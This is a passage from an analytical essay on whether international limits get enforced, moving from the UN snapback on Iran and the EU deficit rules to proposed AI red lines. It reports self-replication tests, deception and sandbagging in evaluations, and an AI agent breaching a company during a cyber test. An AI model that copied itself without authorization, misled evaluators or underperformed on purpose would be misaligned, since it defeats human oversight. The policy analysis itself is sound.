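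In the earlier model's terms, Russia had first kept down the chance that the Council would act on a proven crossing (a), and then reduced the chance that anyone would prove the next one (e). If the Council must renew an investigating body's mandate, a veto can therefore end that body's work just as it can block a penalty.

### Turning the veto around

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, had a rule designed to avoid this problem. Iran had agreed with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear program, and the Security Council would lift the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. The American and European negotiators wanted to be able to restore those sanctions if Iran cheated, without giving Russia or China a chance to block them. The Council endorsed their solution unanimously in July 2015 as part of Resolution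 2231. A document circulated by the United Nations (2025) restates the main steps:

1. A state that takes part in the agreement notifies the Council of what it considers "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. Within 30 days the Council votes on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.
3. If the Council does not adopt the draft, the old sanctions apply again.

In this procedure, called snapback, the Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a veto helps whoever wants the sanctions back. If one permanent member supported Iran and another wanted sanctions restored, Iran's supporter could block them under the procedure of Resolution 2118, but under snapback the other member could restore them with its veto.

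The trigger is also unusually easy to use. An accuser only has to believe that the other side has failed to perform, and needs neither a finding from inspectors nor any standard of proof. This removes most of the delay described in the previous section. It also raises the chance of a mistaken response (f in the earlier model), since a participant could restore the sanctions in error or for reasons of its own.

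The agreement still left room to argue about who counted as a participant. The United States withdrew from it in May 2018 but tried to use snapback in August 2020. In a legal argument circulated by the United Nations (2020), the United States argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and so gave it "a fixed right" to start the process. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed. The Trump administration announced in September that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government acted on this, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim early in 2021.

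### The thirty days of 2025

Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits in 2019, the year after the American withdrawal. Britain, France and Germany could have notified the Council from then on, but they waited six years, because whoever used snapback would be blamed for ending the agreement and each year there was some hope of negotiation. They finally had to decide in 2025 because the right to use snapback would expire on 18 October. An automatic rule still needs someone to start it, and here too a state may prefer to wait or leave the job to others.

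The three governments notified the Council on 28 August, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its stock of enriched uranium and returned to negotiations. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. France did not think this was enough. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the French representative complained that Iran had still not been open about the location of some 450 kilograms of enriched uranium, and called such openness "a minimal demand".

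A draft to keep the sanctions lifted failed in the Council on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese draft to allow another six months failed a week later. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time. The measures due to return included a conventional arms embargo, limits on ballistic missile activity, a ban on enriching uranium, an asset freeze and travel bans, according to RFE/RL's *Last-Minute Bid By Russia, China To Give Iran 6 More Months Fails* (2025).

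The table compares these votes with the earlier ones on Syria.

| Date | Question before the Council | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2013 | Order Syria to disarm | 15 | 0 | 0 | Adopted |
| 28 February 2017 | Impose sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria | 9 | 3 | 3 | Vetoed |
| 24 October 2017 | Extend the Syria investigators' mandate | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |
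| 19 September 2025 | Keep sanctions on Iran lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, so sanctions return |
| 26 September 2025 | Allow six more months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, so sanctions return |

In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the investigation into chemical attacks in Syria, although eleven of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for it. In September 2025 a single American, British or French veto would have been enough to restore UN sanctions on Iran, even if the other fourteen members had voted to keep them lifted.

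### The objections of Russia and China

Russia and China argued that the three European governments had no right to use snapback. China's representative blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal, saying it had deprived Iran of the economic benefits it was promised and left it "no choice" but to scale back its compliance. Russia accused the Europeans of chronically violating the agreement themselves. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification by a participant, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

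China's complaint is reasonable as a matter of fairness, since Iran was still complying when the United States left. It is weaker as a reading of Resolution 2231, because nothing in the three steps makes the right depend on who broke the agreement first. Critics of the notification made a stronger, procedural argument that a participant must first take its complaint through the agreement's own dispute process. The three governments had opened that process in January 2020, so the disagreement was about whether they had properly finished it, and no court had the power to decide.

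After the second vote, Russia's representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." On 18 October, Russia, China and Iran declared that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the Council's authority over Iran's nuclear program had ended with it. The United States and the Europeans said the old sanctions were back in force and binding on every UN member.

### How far states complied

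The European Union and Britain restored their own sanctions within days. *Iran* (2026), by Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council, gives some evidence of compliance elsewhere. By June 2026, the Council's sanctions committee for Iran had received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze. Governments ignoring the freeze would have little reason to request exemptions, so some were evidently applying it. Russia and China wrote in each case that they did not recognize the committee or consider themselves bound.

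The committee could do little else. It decides by consensus, and its members could not agree on the eight experts the UN had proposed to monitor the sanctions, apparently because Russia and China objected. A US proposal to update the list of sanctioned people and companies failed in the same way. The 2015 negotiators had ensured that no veto could block the return of sanctions, but Russia and China could still obstruct enforcement.

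VOA reports that the US government also accused Russia of openly violating the arms embargo, claiming that Moscow supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. The United States is an interested party, but Russia denies that the embargo exists, so by its own account it has no legal reason to observe it.

The dispute also spread to the Council's other work. Massoud (2026) reports in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that members had still not agreed by August on who should lead that year's committees, the longest such delay in the Council's history. An analyst at the International Crisis Group described the delay as Russian retaliation for snapback, with implicit Chinese support. States that enforce a rule against a great power's wishes may therefore face retaliation on unrelated matters.

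### What snapback achieved

Snapback worked inside the Council as its designers intended. Russia and China tried twice to stop it and failed. It also brought a concession during the 30-day period, when Iran reached an inspection agreement on 9 September. That agreement fits Altman's account of the window of credibility, except that the snapback rule fixed the window's length.

Iran did not keep the concession and canceled the agreement in November. The UN sanctions did little additional harm because the United States had restored its own, much harsher sanctions in 2018. The UN sanctions had never banned buying oil, Iran's most important export.

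Once the sanctions were back, the Europeans also had less to offer Iran. Before 27 September, they could promise that the sanctions would not return if Iran cooperated. After that, lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. This weakened the assurance that, in Schelling's account, has to come with a threat.

At the end of February 2026, Israel and the United States began a second, longer air campaign against Iran. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April, but by June they had not settled what would happen to the nuclear program or the sanctions. Five months may have been too short for the renewed sanctions to change Iran's policy, and the war made it impossible to know whether they would have. On 10 September 2026, the day after the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, the sanctions committee still had no chair or experts, according to The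 National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

### A clear number that ministers voted to ignore

The European Union's limit on budget deficits shows what can happen when nobody disputes that a state has crossed the line. In the 1990s, EU members agreed that a government's annual deficit should not exceed 3 percent of national output. A euro country that exceeded the limit and refused to correct the problem could eventually be fined up to half a percent of its output, which for Germany would have been roughly €10 billion. Germany had pushed hardest for the penalties, with countries such as Italy in mind.

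In 2003 France and Germany were both heading for deficits of about 4 percent. Neither government seriously questioned the figures. The European Commission, which monitors national budgets, recommended that the finance ministers give both countries formal notice to cut their deficits, the last stage before penalties. On 25 November the ministers refused, put the procedure on hold and accepted both governments' promises to get below 3 percent by 2005.

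A country could not vote on its own case, but France and Germany could vote on each other's. Larger countries had more votes. In the German case, the other eleven euro countries had 60 votes between them, and giving formal notice required 40. France and Italy had ten each, so they needed only one more country to block it. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain opposed putting the procedure on hold, but together they had only 20 votes.

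The Commission took the ministers to the European Court of Justice. In July 2004 the court annulled their decision to suspend the procedure, because the treaty gave them no such power. But it confirmed that they did not have to adopt the Commission's recommendations, so they could still decline to vote for the next step. The governments loosened the rule in 2005.

In the earlier model, the 3 percent limit made detection (d) and proof (e) almost certain. But the chance of action (a) was close to zero, because the countries that had crossed the line were too large for the rest to punish and helped decide each other's cases.

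The ministers also had an argument on the merits, since both economies were stagnating and a sharp budget cut or a multibillion-euro fine could have made things worse. Romano Prodi, the Commission's president, had called the rules "stupid" in 2002 because they were so rigid. Like Netanyahu's 240 kilograms, the 3 percent figure was only a proxy for the danger, and a government that dislikes a response can always argue that exceeding such a figure isn't necessarily dangerous. Ministers had no reason to fear a catastrophe if they let the breach pass, so the case may understate how firmly states would enforce a limit on something they considered deadly.

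In 2011, during the euro debt crisis, European governments reversed the voting rule so that a penalty the Commission recommends takes effect unless a large majority of ministers votes it down. In 2016 Spain and Portugal were over the limit, and ministers agreed that neither had done enough about it. The Commission then recommended a fine of zero for each, and the ministers accepted. As with snapback, the response still depended on an official or government choosing to start it.

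### Excluding a country from markets

Several groups have proposed how states might respond to a breach of an AI limit. In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposed making a country's access to world markets depend on its AI rules. National regulations should meet a global standard, they wrote, and an international audit should decide whether they do. A country that failed the audit would lose foreign customers for its AI systems.

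A finding about a country's laws would trigger the response, so a single forbidden act by one AI system would not necessarily do so. One advantage is that auditors can examine regulations without proving what happened inside a company. But a country could pass good regulations and not enforce them, so auditors would also have to check enforcement.

The excluded country's developers would lose sales, and their foreign customers would have to do without the product. If that country were the United States, the harm to customers would be heavy, since many companies already depend on American AI systems. Any country that kept buying would gain an advantage over those that stopped, a familiar problem with sanctions.

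States will sometimes exclude a leading power's product anyway, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. China grounded the aircraft in March 2019 after a second one crashed, and the European Union and many other governments followed within two days, before the United States did. They were protecting their own passengers, and airlines had other planes to fly. Governments might act as quickly against one dangerous American AI system if a good substitute existed. Excluding all American systems because Washington's regulations had failed an audit would be far more disruptive, and few governments seem likely to do it.

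China's AI companies sell less abroad, so excluding them would do less harm to the countries imposing the exclusion, but it would also hurt the Chinese companies less. Several of these companies publish their models for anyone to download. A government can forbid its own companies to use such a model, but it cannot easily stop copies from circulating.

### The draft treaty of November 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would ban training AI systems with more than a set amount of computing power, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. The institute believes that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, is likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything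 like present methods.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. The coalition would control exports of AI chips and the equipment for making them. It would impose sanctions and visa bans on a country that held out, and disrupt the development of superintelligence there "if needed". Scher and his colleagues expect that a coalition led by both powers could bring in other potential developers or suppress their work.

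That expectation is reasonable for most countries. A few companies in a few countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so a small group of governments could cut off a violator without waiting for the rest. This makes free-riding less of a problem than it is with ordinary trade sanctions. The chip industry and the countries that host it would bear much of the cost.

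A breach by one of the two leaders would be much harder to answer. If the United States crossed the limit, the council could hardly make a joint decision against one of its two founding members, so China would have to act alone or persuade others to join it. In principle, Taiwan and the Netherlands could badly damage American AI companies by withholding chips and chipmaking machines, but both rely on the United States for defense, the Netherlands through NATO. If China crossed the limit, the United States could tighten export controls, but it has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so the threat would add less pressure than it once did.

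Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, is pessimistic about this. He argues that under an agreement among the NATO countries and China, backed by ordinary countermeasures such as sanctions or a referral to the Security Council, great powers would have only minor material reasons to comply and would do so mainly to protect their reputations. A referral would be useless against China or the United States, since both have a veto.

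Finke mentions an arrangement stronger than snapback, in which each signatory would hold a digital key to the others' AI infrastructure. Any of them could then halt AI development by withholding its key. No committee would have to carry out the response, and the violator could not ignore it. But a single government could also stop everyone's work by mistake or to extract a favor, so states might refuse to join. Finke assumes for his analysis that no such system exists.

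A government that wants to exceed the limit might be able to withdraw from the treaty instead of breaking it. Finke recommends letting members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice, because he argues that states are more likely to join, and less likely to cheat, if they can leave. The other members would have four months to change the government's mind or prepare a response, but a penalty would be harder to justify because the withdrawal would be lawful.

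### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a response that needs no treaty or vote. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. The paper argues that a state close to building superintelligence for itself would threaten the survival of its rivals, who would sabotage the project before it succeeded, using anything from covert interference to open attacks on data centers. Because each side knows this, each should hold back. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and compares it with nuclear deterrence.

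Of the proposals discussed here, this one is the most clearly aimed at the United States and China. It also avoids both problems of group action. A rival that believes its survival is at stake is like the state that gains 15 in the earlier example, so it has reason to act alone. Since no vote takes place, nobody can veto the response.

The saboteur would bear the burden of responding, above all the risk of retaliation by another nuclear power. In the inequality from the section on credibility, both V (what the saboteur gains by responding) and K (what it loses by responding) would be enormous, and the target could not know in advance which would seem larger to the saboteur. Other countries would gain if sabotage prevented a disaster and suffer if it led to a war, but they would have no say in the decision.

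In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that states may not be able to see what they are supposed to deter. Foreign governments can count chips and photograph data centers, but neither is a good measure of how capable an AI system is. A better algorithm can produce a sudden advance without any new buildings, and a project spread over several sites is harder to track. A state might therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

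In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the proposal against such criticism. They argue that a serious attempt at superintelligence would be visible to rivals because it would need very large computing facilities and many skilled people, and because foreign intelligence services can penetrate AI companies. They add that a rival would not need perfect knowledge to be worried enough to act.

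This answer is convincing as long as progress depends on enormous data centers, but less so if a company can make the decisive advance on computers it already uses for other work. A state may also attack on imperfect knowledge, but a government that expects sabotage on suspicion alone has less reason to show restraint and more reason to hide its work. Iran has restricted inspectors' access since it was attacked in June 2025, which suggests that other governments might do the same after a first attack.

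### The European Union's powers since August 2026

One response already exists in law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which include the systems behind the leading chatbots. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If its evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a large-scale risk, it can order the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the European Union or have the company withdraw it. It can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

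These are penalties for breaking European law, since there is no international limit to enforce. If there were one and European law contained a matching rule, the Commission could use the same powers after a breach. It would not need a vote by the finance ministers or a similar body, and no government would have to punish another directly, because the target would be a company. The powers might never apply to a developer that kept a dangerous model for its own use outside Europe.

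A restriction would hurt European businesses too, because they would lose a tool that their competitors elsewhere could still use. The European Union might also face retaliation. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case, and Trump threatened tariffs in response. In December it fined the social network X €120 million under its rules for online platforms. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with those rules, from entering the United States.

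The Commission imposed both fines despite American pressure, so it would probably fine an American AI company for a clear breach. It could fine a Chinese company too, though one with few customers in Europe could leave the market without losing much revenue. Ordering an American company to withdraw a model that much of European industry relied on would be far more serious, and the Commission's 2016 recommendation of zero fines suggests that it might avoid giving such an order.

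## When a categorical AI limit would count as crossed

The European Commission can penalize an AI company only for breaking a rule. Governments enforcing an international limit would likewise first have to find that a particular system had crossed it. Supporters of categorical limits think a flat prohibition makes that finding easiest. A system either copied itself without permission or did not, and if it did, the copying happened on a particular date. Governments then know when the time for a response began, which matters if a violator's fear of retaliation fades within weeks, as Altman argues.

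Governments also do not have to agree on how dangerous the act was. One may think an unauthorized copy has one chance in a hundred of leading to disaster and another may think one in a million, yet both can support the same ban and accept the same finding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five governments must all accept a finding before they act together, and that each decides independently. If each has a 0.9 chance of accepting that the system copied itself, the chance that all five accept is about 0.59. If the facts are less clear and each government's chance falls to 0.6, the joint chance falls to about 0.08. Real governments influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but a modest loss of clarity can make agreement much less likely.

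Schelling made a similar argument about poison gas in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Armies can keep to a limit of no gas more easily than to a limit of some gas, because "some" leaves them to settle how much, where and in what circumstances. Obama's threshold of a "whole bunch" of chemical weapons raised the same questions. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* campaign adds the political argument that red lines are the minimum that states can agree on, since even rivals want to avoid disasters that would spread across borders.

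All of this assumes that the drafters have found wording that really does produce a yes or a no.

### The wording of two prohibitions

The Beijing statement that IDAIS issued in March 2024 lists five red lines. They cover AI systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks, or deceive their designers and regulators. The *Global Call* gives a longer list of examples, including AI control over nuclear launches, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and systems that people cannot shut down immediately. Both texts cover self-replication and cyberattacks, but in different words.

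| | Beijing statement | *Global Call* (examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | No system should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance" | No development or deployment of systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without "explicit human authorization" |
| Cyberattack | No system should be able to carry out attacks autonomously that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | No "uncontrolled release" of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure |

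The Beijing wording on self-replication applies to every AI system, however small, and treats creating a new system "of similar or greater abilities" as copying. A treaty would probably need to set a minimum size or ability, so that a student's experiment did not count as a violation. IDAIS suggests that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and the ban could use the same thresholds.

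The two texts also differ on whether a human must help. Suppose an engineer approves a plan for an AI system to train its successor overnight, then goes home. The engineer has authorized the work but not assisted in it, so the system crosses the Beijing line but not the one in the *Global Call*. AI companies are moving toward this way of working, so whether many of them are in breach could depend on the word "assistance". It can also be unclear whether approval was "explicit". For example, a customer may let an AI agent start programs on its rented servers without mentioning copies, and the agent may start a second copy of itself to finish a job sooner.

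Both texts forbid an ability as well as an act. This has the advantage that a laboratory test could reveal the problem before anything happens outside. But ability is a matter of degree. If a system succeeds in a fraction q of its attempts, the chance that testers see at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.01, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent in ten attempts and 99 percent in five hundred, so the same system would usually pass the shorter test and almost always fail the longer one. A ban on an ability therefore needs to state a success rate and a number of attempts. This makes the categorical limit depend on a probability again, but testers can measure this one by counting, which nobody can do with the chance of a catastrophe.

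A ban on the act alone would avoid the problem, because a single real event would show that the limit had been crossed. But by then, a copy of the AI might be running on a machine its developer cannot reach.

The Beijing line on cyberattacks depends on how much damage they cause. Drafters would have to say how large a financial loss counts as serious, and victims often need months to add up their losses. An attack on a simulated network causes no loss, so a test there can show only what the system would probably have done to a real one. Tests can also reach real networks, as happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

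The word "autonomously" again raises the question of human help. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude in a spying campaign against about thirty organizations. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions in each operation. Governments could disagree about whether that was an autonomous attack or a human attack with a powerful tool. The attackers also sought information, so it is unclear whether the victims suffered "equivalent harm".

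The *Global Call* forbids an uncontrolled release, which is easier to establish than damage. But a developer would not cross the line by keeping a dangerous agent for its own use or selling it only to customers it has checked. The campaign also wants the ban to cover systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. That depends partly on how fast the defenders are, so a system that crosses the line one year could fall within the limit the next.

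Neither text settles who would rule on a disputed case. IDAIS relies on evidence from developers and an international audit, while the *Global Call* relies on national regulators and a verification body modeled on the IAEA. Both arrangements depend on tests that a system cannot cheat. The Beijing line on deception partly addresses this by forbidding systems that can consistently mislead designers or regulators about their ability to cross the other four lines. Otherwise, a model that performed badly on purpose would look safe. But a system that was good at deception would also be hard to catch breaking this line.

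### What AI researchers said about red lines

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, mostly about AI systems that could take over AI research. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

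The participants were split on whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw practical difficulties. Almost all participants favored measures to make AI development more transparent. Five clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often before the interviewer raised the comparison. One of the five wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring so that people could make informed decisions as events unfolded.

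Field and colleagues call the main difficulty the specification problem. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. The researcher was discussing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster until people are no longer needed. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" describes that danger, but nobody knows how to measure it. A ban on scoring above 80 percent on a particular test of research skill is easy to apply, but a harmless system might score 85 and a dangerous one 75. Netanyahu's limit of 240 kilograms of uranium was also an imperfect measure of the danger it was meant to prevent.

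A broad, vaguely worded ban on AI that improves AI could cover ordinary tools. One participant pointed out that even the software programmers use to make code run faster contains some intelligence. Another said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules. Some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or a degree of surveillance they could not justify. Outsiders might also never see the system that crossed the line. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep systems that automate research for their own use, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly.

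The participants also worried about timing. A former company researcher said that a line drawn too early could hold back useful work, while one drawn too late would be useless when people needed it. Another participant expected any threshold chosen now to look "pretty silly" later. In 2019, for example, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, but a ban set slightly above that model's abilities would now cover practically every chatbot.

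One participant, who had also left a leading AI company, described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule ignores circumstances, so it will sometimes stop harmless work, but it also leaves little room for a company with a launch date to argue that its case is different. This may be the study's best argument for categorical limits, though it was one person's remark. Syria and the EU deficit rules both show that governments use room to argue when they have it. But the deficit rule was itself very crude, and ministers still declined to punish France and Germany. A crude rule makes it harder to dispute that a limit was crossed, but it does much less to ensure that anyone responds.

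The study shows which arguments researchers make, but it is weak evidence of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, most of whom did not take part, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal networks and recommendations. One author developed the categories for sorting the answers, and an AI model helped classify participants' positions. The questions about red lines concerned automated AI research, which is harder to define than an unauthorized copy or a cyberattack. Seven participants worked for companies that a limit on that research would bind, although they raised much the same problems as the academics.

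### How the proposers answer the specification problem

IDAIS would address this by putting the burden of proof on developers. A developer would have to demonstrate convincingly that its system will not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". Regulators would then not need a perfect definition of self-replication, because any doubt would count against the developer. Iran's duty to account for its nuclear material worked in a similar way. But no developer can currently prove this about a large AI model. If regulators insisted on proof, they would be banning all advanced systems, and if they accepted less, they would again have to judge how much evidence is enough. Even a quantitative guarantee would presumably mean only that the chance of crossing a line is below some number.

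The Beijing signatories knew the lines needed more work. They wanted researchers to develop ways of testing them before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing one, and they called on AI developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* leaves exact definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats, who it says can build on existing work. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Several have since published capability thresholds that governments could harmonize and strengthen. The campaign also reports that six workshops in five countries each arrived at the same six areas of concern, among them loss of control and offensive cyber capabilities. This is encouraging, but the disputes above are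 about wording, and people who agree on an area of concern may still disagree about how to word a limit on it.

The independent body proposed to oversee a treaty could revise the tests as the technology changes, without governments having to renegotiate. That would address much of the complaint about rigidity.

The campaigners cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent, and its drafting suggests a stronger reply than either group gives. The convention bans chemical weapons in general and also lists particular chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Chlorine is not on the lists, but using it as a weapon still breaks the treaty. An AI treaty could forbid a danger in general terms and use measurable tests to decide which systems inspectors examine. A misleading test score would then lead to an unnecessary inspection rather than an unjustified penalty. Governments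 would still have to argue about whether hard cases broke the general ban, which can take a long time, as it did with Syria.

### The self-replication claim of December 2024

Nine months after the Beijing statement, Xudong Pan and three colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed one of the statement's red lines. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they tested two freely downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. They gave each model software for operating a computer and told it to make a separate working copy of itself. Without human help, Meta's model succeeded in half of its trials and Alibaba's in nine out of ten.

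Pan and his colleagues noted that OpenAI and Google had given their own leading models the lowest risk rating for self-replication. OpenAI's model was more capable than either of the two that had passed the Fudan test, so the disagreement came mainly from what each group had tested. Companies generally tested for more, such as whether a model could obtain outside computing power. Skeptics objected that copying files is a routine computer operation, and that in the Fudan experiment the model's files were already on the machine, the researchers had set up everything it needed, and they had asked it to make the copy.

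The Fudan researchers had a good case that their models crossed the line as the Beijing statement words it. The statement says that no system should be *able* to copy itself without human approval and assistance, and these models needed no assistance. The researchers had approved the copying, but the models would presumably have been just as able to do it for someone with no right to approve it. The result was much weaker evidence that AI was about to spread across the internet beyond anyone's control. A government that imposed sanctions because of it would have been punishing Meta and Alibaba for models that anyone could already download and copy by hand.

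The Fudan group tested more systems in 2025 and reported that 11 of 32 could replicate themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute instead divided self-replication into the steps a system would have to complete in the real world, such as obtaining resources, getting hold of its own files, and keeping a copy running. In *RepliBench* (2025), they tested five leading models on 20 kinds of task. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20, but on only nine in their hardest versions. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly. In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent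 in 2025.

Those results weaken one of the main arguments for a categorical limit, at least where the limit forbids an ability. A real copying incident happens on a particular date, but when an ability's success rate rises from 5 to 60 percent over two years, no date marks the crossing unless drafters have chosen a success rate in advance and said whose test counts. The date also depends heavily on how the ability is defined. The forecasts cited by the *Global Call* put the median date for AI systems able to replicate and spread on the internet in 2027, three years after the Fudan researchers said that models had crossed the line.

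No government had promised to respond to self-replication, and none announced a response to the Fudan claim.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Capability thresholds at AI companies come closer to complete red lines, because a company states in advance what it will do when a model reaches one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model was Critical if, for example, it could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. The rule was to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified safeguards good enough for such a model.

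In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, according to *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026). On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organizations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

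The threshold clearly had an effect, because OpenAI publicly declared a crossing it could have kept quiet about and restricted a product it wanted to sell. But people who had heard only the phrase "halt further development" may have been surprised to see a Critical model on sale within the week. The sale was consistent with OpenAI's commitment, which required a halt only until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote the standard for those safeguards and decided when it had met it.

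The company also acted first because it could not rule out a crossing, and only later on a positive finding. Anthropic did much the same in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with making weapons. This is a cautious response to an unclear test, but it means that in practice each company acted on its own doubt. An outside body would struggle to prove that a more confident company should have had the same doubt.

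### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

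Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would not make the world safer if less careful rivals kept going. The argument is serious, and it describes the same free-riding that weakens sanctions. But those rivals also existed in 2023, and the pledge was worth something only if Anthropic kept it when that became difficult. Anthropic at least published the change, so critics could see it. A company could instead keep its pledge on paper and quietly interpret its test results more leniently.

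### When the judge is also the party bound

With a company threshold, the same organization declares the line, is bound by it and judges whether it has crossed it. This makes checking easier, because the company can examine the model and its records whenever it likes, without asking a hostile government for access. The judgment can also be faster. OpenAI went from doubt to a formal designation in less than a month, far faster than any international body blamed Syria for an attack.

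The response is the weak point, because a threat deters when someone else will carry it out, and a company that threatens itself can always decide not to. For a company, the cost of following through (K in the earlier inequality) is mostly lost sales and ground lost to rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its gains from following through are worth 10, a restricted release costs 4 and an open-ended pause costs 30. The company will restrict the release but find a reason not to pause.

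The two cases fit this pattern. OpenAI declared that a line had been crossed when it could respond with safeguards and restrictions, and Anthropic removed a response that might have stopped its work altogether. Two cases prove little, and both companies would say they were exercising good judgment. Still, a company will find it easier to admit crossing a line when the admission has mild consequences. Unlike Assad, a company can also move the line before reaching it.

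An outside limit could change the calculation, because rivals would have to stop too and each company would lose less by pausing. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported at the start of December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. The columnists took this as an admission that the companies do not trust themselves to control what they are making. It could equally mean that the companies distrust one another, as Anthropic's reasoning in February suggests.

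### The public statements of late 2026

Governments made several statements on AI in the autumn of 2026 that a reader could mistake for red lines. The first was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published on 21 September with the support of 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and South Africa. Most of it concerns testing and common standards, but the leaders also asked UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This proposal has a trigger and a response, although the response is only a meeting. An automatic meeting would be useful if it brought governments together while a violator was still worried, but the leaders did not define the thresholds. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), governments would have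 to negotiate them later, and neither the United States nor China signed.

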